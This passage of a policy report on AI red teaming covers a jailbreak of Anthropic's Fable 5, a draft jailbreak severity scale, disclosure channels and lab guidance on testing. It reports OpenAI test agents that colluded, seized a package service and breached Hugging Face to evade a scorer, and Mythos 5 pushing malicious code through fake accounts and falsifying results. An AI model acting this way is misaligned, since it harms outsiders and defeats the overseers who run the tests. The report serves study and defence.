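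Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, also questioned the legal basis, telling Herrera and Nolan that the government was relying on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of Congress asked for the test results behind the directive. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction.

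On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How serious the bypass was

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Her account appears in *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026). The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. The model refused to do a security review but wrote patches when asked to repair the code, and the researchers turned its output by hand into scripts to test the patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can patch it, so an attacker could use the same kind of request to look for flaws in someone else's software.

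Moussouris didn't consider this a guardrail bypass, because defenders need this kind of help. Stamos told Axios that the model's ability to write proofs of concept, which show that a vulnerability can be exploited, seemed to have alarmed the White House. Proofs of concept help both attackers and defenders. He said only the Mythos models could turn them into fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic confirmed that Fable 5 had written one such demonstration, then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

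The government was worried that a guardrail had failed, while Anthropic argued that the failure had given attackers nothing new. On the first point, Anthropic's defence is weaker than it sounds. It described the behaviour as routine defensive work within its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. But Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should block, published on 2 July, includes exploit development as a high-risk activity. The one demonstration appears to be exploit development, which would mean the guardrail let through something it was meant to stop.

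Anthropic has a better case on what attackers gained, but its tests cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were already known and fairly simple. We can't tell from these tests whether the same request would have led Fable 5 to find harder flaws that weaker models miss. According to Stamos, Amazon did not claim that it would. Trying the technique on harder flaws would have addressed the government's concern directly, but neither side appears to have published such a test.

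#### The new classifier

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would weaken the model for defenders, and she was at least partly right, because the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

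The new block probably does little to hinder an attacker, because blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's tests showed could find the same vulnerabilities. The 99% figure also applies only to a technique that Anthropic already knew about. Google's retest of Gemini showed that a repaired model can perform much better against old attacks than against new ones.

Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". It doesn't give CAISI's attack budget or results, so readers can't check their assessment. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) states that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim that. Anthropic adjusted its safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and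 safeguards* (2026).

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic had complained in June that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. On 2 July it published a draft of one, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

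| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (score of 4) |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability (score of 0) | It works on many different targets or tasks |
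| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (score of 0) | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

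Two of the axes involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help a skilled hacker or only a novice, and it is lower if many of the answers are wrong and an expert has to pick out the correct ones. Ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models.

Assessors start with capability gain. If it is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise they add the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. They may then raise that level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

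- The model has produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, because it exploits a fundamental ability of the model.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with others that remain open.

Mitchell (2026) reports two of Anthropic's example ratings in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A harmless example of a standard database attack from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

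Because the scores are added, a jailbreak that is broad, easy and public but adds little capability can get the same total as one that gives experts a dangerous new ability but is known to only one trusted tester. The option to raise a level helps with the second case. The rule against lowering a level stops a company from downgrading a jailbreak when it dislikes the total, but not from giving low scores in the first place, and a zero for capability gain ends the assessment.

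#### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking an AI model to find the flaw.

In the version set in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. If the technique found only this one flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, but assessors could still raise the level, because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

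In the present-day version, the model finds the same flaw, but every security scanner can now detect it. The capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak is CJS-0 even if it is public and works every time.

A CJS level therefore means little without a date and a list of the tools that the assessors used for comparison. If a rival company releases an equally capable model with weak guardrails, jailbreaks of the well-guarded model no longer give attackers extra capability, so their level drops towards CJS-0 even though attackers as a group are better off.

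On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would also be CJS-0, because other models could do everything in the report. The scale thus makes Anthropic's main argument from June, that other models could do the same, the first thing assessors check. This is a reasonable place to start, but it creates a problem for red teams, which often use known vulnerabilities because the results are easy to check and put nobody at risk. If assessors score only what the tester demonstrated, such a test would earn a zero even when the technique also works on unknown flaws. To avoid this, assessors would need to try the technique on harder targets before scoring it.

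The government could have cited Moussouris's view that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed, since the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise the severity level. But Anthropic's wording is unclear on whether assessors may still raise the level after a zero has stopped the scoring.

### Analysis: scoring what an AI attacker finds

Public accounts credit the Amazon bypass to human researchers. AI attackers will probably find many later bypasses, and two of the severity scale's axes are hard to apply to those. The scores discussed here are inferences from Anthropic's wording, not Anthropic's own ratings.

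Ease of weaponization measures human effort, and Anthropic's June outline gives a low score to a jailbreak that needs many retries. An attack that works once in 200 attempts deserves a low score if a person types each attempt, but a high one if a script makes them, because the human effort is then only a few minutes. Two assessors following the same rubric could give the same attack very different scores unless they agree on who or what makes the attempts.

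Discoverability has a further problem, which UK AISI's automated search illustrates, since it was slow to develop but cheap to run. UK AISI tested it on biological misuse, which the CJS scale doesn't cover, but the same axes could apply. The scores depend on whether assessors rate the text that the search found or the program that found it:

| | The jailbreak text | The program while UK AISI keeps it private | The program if a working copy became public |
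| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of weaponization | High, since the attacker only has to reuse the text | Low, since a company researcher needed weeks to reproduce it with help | High, since the computer does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Low while UK AISI withholds it | Low | Full score |
| Effect of blocking the text | The jailbreak stops working | The program can search for another | The program can search for another |

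Rating the program would show that, even after blocking the text, the developer still has to detect the search itself, for example by monitoring accounts. If only the text were rated, the problem would look solved as soon as the developer blocked that text.

Secrecy is also less useful when searching for jailbreaks is cheap. Anthropic gives a discoverability score of 0 when a trusted reporter keeps a technique confidential, which makes sense if nobody else is likely to find it. But about one in 16 of the random combinations that FAR.AI tried on Grok 4.5 was a universal jailbreak, so keeping any one of them secret would protect very little. CNAS believes that a new generation of attacks has made jailbreaks easier to find, and notes that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. CNAS doesn't say how much of that work was automated.

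An AI attacker might also find fifty jailbreaks that each expose a single vulnerability. Each would score 0 for breadth, but having all fifty would be close to having a broad jailbreak. Assessors could raise the level because the jailbreaks can be combined, but only if somebody noticed this.

Assessors could score each finding twice, once for a person working alone and once for a person with the best attack software available, and record the queries, money and human hours behind each score. The second score should also account for the bans that heavy traffic would trigger.

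### Comparisons with other severity scores

The closest precedent is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, welcomes Anthropic's scale but warns that organisations have often misused CVSS. A CVSS score doesn't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to them. But US government agencies based their repair deadlines on these scores for years, until the federal cybersecurity agency switched them to a decision procedure that considers such factors. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

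The CJS scale partly avoids this problem, since capability gain and discoverability both depend on what attackers already have. But none of its axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak, or what the jailbroken model can access. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on an agent that controls a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot.

CNAS proposed four axes on 26 June, before Anthropic published its outline. Three of them, universality, "unlocks" (how dangerous the content is) and diffusion, roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak lasts for a single exchange, a whole conversation or a long agent task. Depth would be a useful addition, because an attack that fails after one answer can't get an agent to complete an intrusion. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to make the assessment,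 whereas Anthropic describes a rubric that companies could apply themselves.

The bug bounty programme 0DIN already uses a formula, set out in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested companies whose models are affected, and BM is the share of tested models affected. The other two terms cover how well the technique works across subjects and how dangerous the outputs are. A jailbreak that works on every model from every company gets 4 points out of 10 from BV and BM, while one that affects models from one company in five and one model in ten overall gets 0.65. Automated tests can measure BV and BM by rerunning the attack. But the formula has no term for what attackers could already do without the jailbreak, which was the central issue in the Fable 5 dispute.

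There is also no agreement on who should own a shared scale. The newsletter Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates, and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, which is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. Its author is a founding member of that OWASP project and so has an interest in the suggestion, but the concern about ownership is fair. In late November 2026 Anthropic still described the CJS scale as an early draft, and no other developer or government appears to have adopted it.

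### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Amazon could report its finding directly to Anthropic, and its chief executive could call the Treasury Secretary. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that most people who find a jailbreak have far fewer options. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks.

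Both companies run bug bounties that pay outsiders for reporting flaws related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades the findings they submit by an unpublished rubric. The agreements can prevent researchers from discussing a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it, and may also prevent them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

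Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google has argued that such programmes are unsuitable for jailbreaks, which take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

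The suspension led Anthropic to set up a more open channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme is unpaid and doesn't cover biology or chemistry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic was more open about cybersecurity because it was under more outside pressure there, not because the risk was greater.

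They support the CJS scale but object to companies grading their own failures, because a company that advertises its model's resistance has a reason to rate a jailbreak as minor. They want published rubrics and appeals to an independent expert. For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. The jailbreak would stay secret for a limited time while the companies fix it. If a clearinghouse had existed in June, somebody other than Anthropic could have checked whether weaker models matched Fable 5 before the government acted.

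Automated attackers would make a clearinghouse harder to run. FAR.AI, for example, could report its 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 separately or together. If the clearinghouse paid for each jailbreak, a researcher could earn more by rerunning the same search with small changes than by looking for a new weakness. The clearinghouse could avoid this by grouping reports that share a fix and paying once for each group, but it would need the developers' help to identify those reports.

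## Test agents that attacked outside systems in 2026

The Amazon researchers who tested Fable 5 decided what to attack and when to stop. When software runs the attacks, it makes many of those decisions. In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents attacked outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were of the agents' own abilities, not of another model's guardrails, but the incidents matter for automated red teaming because an AI attacker is also a model instructed to keep trying until an attack succeeds.

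### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while they were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The benchmark measures whether an agent can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack, which the agent proves by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the benchmark in sandboxes without direct internet access. It switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

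Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service that supplied software packages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

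The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR points out that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. It says they went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. METR's account seems better supported, because it explains why agents that already had the answer kept going. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer never made the check that the agents were trying to get around.

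The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

METR's figures are approximate. Its team had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, and it relied for much of the reading on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period for the investigation, which ended on 13 July, and the two organisations agreed not to cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own inquiry had worked. The account of how OpenAI noticed the breach therefore comes only from OpenAI.

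#### Warnings and detection

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the package service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

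The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and within 13 hours they had administrator access to parts of its infrastructure. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, about unusual activity inside its research systems. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI thus connected its agents to the break-in nine days after they first ran commands at Hugging Face, and a week after Hugging Face had stopped them.

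#### What the companies changed

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and stopped all training and use of the research model. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and is extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and testing. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its alerts now also page someone within minutes on any day of the week. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

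OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the breach, when it knew what to look for. The June alert reached staff, who let the run continue, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than the new monitors.

### Claude Mythos 5 in UK AISI's test

UK AISI's incident happened in the same month, while the institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks in 122 runs. It had left internet access on and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, to measure what a capable attacker could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

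In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute had no monitoring designed for the tests themselves. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no solution within its scope. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since the agent also went out of scope in runs with correct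 instructions.

#### The replay experiments

In October, UK AISI researchers published a study of why this had happened, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary to stay within its context window. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

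The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits.

An explicit ban worked much better. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. At 12%, ten independent runs that reached the same point would have a 72% chance of producing at least one attack. A ban in the main instructions might be more effective than one in a summary, but the researchers did not test this here.

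Mythos 5 often justified its actions by stating that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons for this claim were poor. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding tool as proof that the maintainer was an AI agent, although plenty of human programmers use such tools. Every clearly invalid reason that the researchers found favoured continuing. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm it.

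Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 each did so in at most 1% of runs.

The low rates are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 usually held back because of practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The newer Claude models more often suspected an alignment test, and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs the model stated that its tool results were fabricated.

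#### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day as UK AISI. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

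Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of the test. UK AISI takes the more cautious position that its results can't separate the two explanations, which seems right for its own data.

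### Rules of engagement for people and agents

Before a human red team starts work, its members normally sign rules of engagement that list the systems they may attack, the methods they may use and whom to call if something goes wrong. A tester who ignores these rules can lose the contract or their career or, in serious cases, go to prison. Human testers still make mistakes and occasionally break the rules, but they have strong reasons to stop and ask when they are unsure.

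An agent can read the same document, but nobody can sue it or refuse to hire it again. Mythos 5 could also correctly state that an attack was out of scope and then carry it out, so checking that an agent understands the rules is not enough. UK AISI (2026) concludes that the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Written rules are still worth including. The explicit ban stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 samples. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models compromised outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software that the company gives its coding customers. Rules also make clear afterwards what counted as a violation, but the people who set up the test are still responsible for it.

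### Which safeguards a message-only attacker needs

The AI attackers in the *Nature Communications* experiment could only exchange messages with a target. An attacker with only that ability can't scan a network or open an account, so it needs fewer restrictions than the agents in these incidents. The measures that OpenAI and UK AISI adopted still partly apply to it.

#### Isolation

OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes, and UK AISI now requires testers to justify giving an agent internet access. UK AISI can also run tests without using real systems. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) used language models to simulate the whole environment, which made the test less realistic.

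When the attacker can only send messages, the target needs isolation more than the attacker does. If the target is an agent that can send email or spend money, a successful prompt injection can make it send real emails or spend real money. A tester who attacks the online shop's refund agent should therefore connect that agent to a dummy payment account.

This reasoning no longer holds once the attacker has tools, as Lasso Security's attackers did. An attacker that can run code and install software to improve its attacks needs to be fully isolated, because OpenAI's agents got out through the service that supplied their software.

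#### Limits on scope

UK AISI now limits in advance what an agent could do if it went beyond its task, and checks that the task can be solved by the intended route. For an attacker that can only send messages, the harness can enforce most of the scope by delivering messages to one target and stopping after a set number. The attacker then can't contact anyone else, whatever it concludes about who is real. The harness can't easily restrict content, though, so a test meant to cover refund fraud might drift into questions about poisons unless a filter or a person checks the messages.

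Checking that the task has a solution is harder in red teaming, because the tester doesn't know whether the target has a weakness. An attacker facing a very strong guardrail may be in much the same position as an agent given an impossible ExploitGym task. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended routes, and an attacker trained only to succeed could learn to do the same. If the attacker can only send messages, its most likely shortcut is to fool the judge, as one of Nasr and colleagues' attackers did by repeating a phrase. Testers can make this less likely by letting the attacker report failure without a penalty, and they should check a sample of its successes by hand.

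#### Live monitoring

Both organisations now monitor tests as they run. Searching the records later can miss incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had gained access to real systems during misconfigured tests. The scan missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August.

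An attacker that can only send messages can do less damage in an hour, so monitoring it is less urgent. Monitoring would still catch an attacker that has quietly stopped attacking, or a target that has started giving out dangerous information. Monitors shouldn't rely on the attacker's explanation of its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

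The test record also needs protection from tampering. METR found falsified tool results in at least 96 of its transcripts, all of them apparently small trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. An attacker that can only send messages can't alter a log that the harness writes, so records of its conversations are more reliable evidence.

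#### Authority to stop

OpenAI's rule that staff should pause a test when in doubt would suit tests with any automated attacker. People can see a warning, understand roughly what is happening and still leave the test running, as happened with the June alert. If an attacker can only send messages, the tester could set stopping conditions beforehand, such as a spending limit, the discovery of a universal jailbreak, or any sign that the target has acted on a real system. Software can enforce the spending limit automatically, which is useful when a search may send 800,000 queries, as UK AISI's did against GPT-5's classifier.

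#### Prompt notice

UK AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, about the incident before publishing its report on 4 August, and the two worked together to notify the users the model had contacted. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. Whether or not the law requires a report, quick notice lets the victim replace stolen credentials and look for further damage.

When the attacker can only send messages, the people to notify are usually the target's owner and other companies whose models have the same weakness. They need the conversation in which the attack succeeded and the exact version of the target. If the attack reached a real customer's data or money through the target's tools, that customer needs to know as quickly as the victim of any other breach.

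## What official guidance and law ask of red teaming

Official guidance offers limited help with automated attackers because it was written mostly for human testers or fixed sets of questions. The main exception is a Japanese guide that treats AI attackers as a separate method. OpenAI and UK AISI worked out most of their new safeguards themselves, after agents in their tests had attacked outside systems. European Union law requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, whether the attacker is a person or an AI system. The American states with frontier AI laws mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

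### Japan's guide

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) is voluntary advice for companies that build or provide systems based on large language models. The newest edition, version 1.10, came out in March 2025 and added a worked example. It divides red teaming into three methods:

| Method | How it works | Advantages | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
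| Automated tools | Software sends attacks from a prepared database, one after another | Covers known attacks efficiently, and testers can repeat the run exactly | Can't go beyond the database or adapt to a particular system |
| Manual work | Skilled people choose each attack in light of the last reply | Resembles a real attack | Depends on the tester's knowledge and skill |
| AI agents | An agent receives a goal and a strategy and writes the attacks | Saves experts' time and sometimes finds attacks they might not think of | The agent's instructions need tuning by someone who knows how |

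The third method covers attackers like those in the *Nature Communications* experiment. UK AISI's search program doesn't fit neatly under any heading, because it generates new text but doesn't plan from a strategy.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's first edition had the same three headings in September 2024, before most of the evidence on reasoning models as attackers existed. The institute still presents agents as a supplement to human experts. Later evidence supports its warning about tuning, because Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers ran without supervision but needed a prompt that the researchers had tested extensively.

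The guide also recommends working in stages. Testers first try a wide range of known attacks to learn which tricks work on the target, because one trick may serve many purposes. Next, they adapt the successful tricks to the particular system and check whether an attack does damage once it reaches the system's other parts. At the online shop, a scan might show that the chatbot obeys any text formatted as a manager's note. The testers would then put such a note in a returns form to see whether the refund agent pays. The Japan AI Safety Institute thinks attack tools alone are enough only for the first stage, so people have to test the whole system.

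#### The judge and the records

The institute warns that automated scans produce many false positives, and advises having experts confirm a scan's apparent successes by hand. Before the test, the team should also decide whether to point out that an attack might work, give evidence that it probably would, or show that it does. An attack success rate based on the first standard would be much higher than one based on the last, so readers need to know which the team chose.

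The guidance gives separate advice on records for automated tools and manual testing, but not for AI agents. Testers using automated tools should keep every log the tool can produce. Manual testers should route their messages through a proxy, a relay that stores each attack, and take screenshots of successful attacks. Keeping all the logs would be a good start, but a tool might log only the messages it sent and omit the attacking model's version, instructions and refusals. Without those, a client couldn't tell whether a low success rate was due to a strong guardrail or to an attacking model that had stopped attacking.

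The institute wants the records partly so that testers can repeat a successful attack after a fix and check that it now fails. A good retest of an AI agent also includes new attacks, because Google found that Gemini 2.5 resisted old attacks far better than new ones.

#### The report

The red team's report should give the date, the preconditions, the routes of attack, the scenarios and the items checked. For each successful attack, it should add the purpose, the actual messages and replies, why the team counted it as a success, and the risk it creates. The report should also state whether the system's operator noticed the attack, and include suggested repairs. The managers responsible for the system then write a final report that also covers the effect on the business.

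This would give the shop a good account of any weakness the team found. It might not be enough to calculate or compare attack success rates, because the list doesn't include the number of attempts, the attack budget or the judge's error rates. The team should also document high-risk scenarios that it decided not to run for legal or ethical reasons, which is especially useful for interpreting a clean result.

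The institute wrote the guide's precautions for red teaming in general, but they suit automated attackers quite well. Before starting, the team agrees on criteria for stopping and on whom to contact if something goes wrong. It reports urgent flaws immediately instead of waiting for the final report. It respects the provider's limits on queries. A search like UK AISI's, with 660,000 queries, would normally need the provider's agreement.

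The team may also ask the owner to suspend some monitoring so that the test doesn't flood it with alerts. This is sensible for a short manual test, but in an automated search it may remove the guardrail most likely to catch the attack. The report should therefore make clear that the owner had turned it off.

### American and international guidance on evaluation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, writes voluntary guidance that companies and other governments often follow. In January 2026 it published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

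In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI institutes and related bodies, built on this draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. "Automated" here means that software grades the answers. The network acknowledges that testers can automate some red teaming, but it excludes all red teaming from the document, along with most questions specific to agents. The document therefore contains nothing about choosing an AI attacker, setting its budget or isolating it.

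Some of the advice would still help with the judge. The network recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and calls this one of the most important differences from human grading. It also says that grading should be the same for every model in a comparison, but that prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. The evaluator should then record each change and its effect.

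That distinction also applies to adaptive attacks, where the messages have to differ between targets. But the human check must include a sample of answers from each target, because a judge's error rates can differ between models.

The network also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour tests that a machine can score easily. A red team might, for example, run many tests of whether an agent sent an email and few of whether a chatbot manipulated someone over several weeks.

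#### Misuse, general testing and vocabulary

Another NIST document covers a related subject, how developers can manage the risk that people deliberately misuse their models. The *Guidelines* (2024) page of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, lists the document as a second draft, with comments due in March 2025.

In August 2026 NIST published a more general draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, to help organisations design tests for their own purposes. It describes four stages and an assessment made up of several "events". It doesn't mention red teaming, though an organisation could presumably make an automated attack one of its events. Because each organisation designs its own assessment, two that follow the framework could still produce attack success rates that can't be compared.

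NIST's most recent draft, from 9 November 2026, is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). It classifies attacks on AI by features such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs. The draft concentrates on agents and is open for comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier NIST drafts used "artificial intelligence", so its SI systems include today's ordinary AI systems.

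These categories would help a tester write a threat model, and they apply equally well to human experts and AI attackers because both can have the same goal and knowledge of the target. But this is a vocabulary that NIST intends other standards to build on, and it doesn't include a testing procedure.

CAISI has argued that security evaluations must constantly adapt, because real attackers tailor their methods to each target. It was arguing for human contests, but the reasoning applies just as well to adaptive AI attackers. In January 2026, CAISI also asked the public for information on securing agents. Its request (Federal Register, 2026) notes that agents may pursue the wrong objectives even without an attacker. The request also describes controls that organisations already use, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, but it doesn't oblige anyone to adopt them.

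### The American practices for tests that go wrong

In October 2026, US agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged developers to strengthen their sandboxes, addressing the kind of failure that had occurred in July (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). This was the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments, but it is voluntary.

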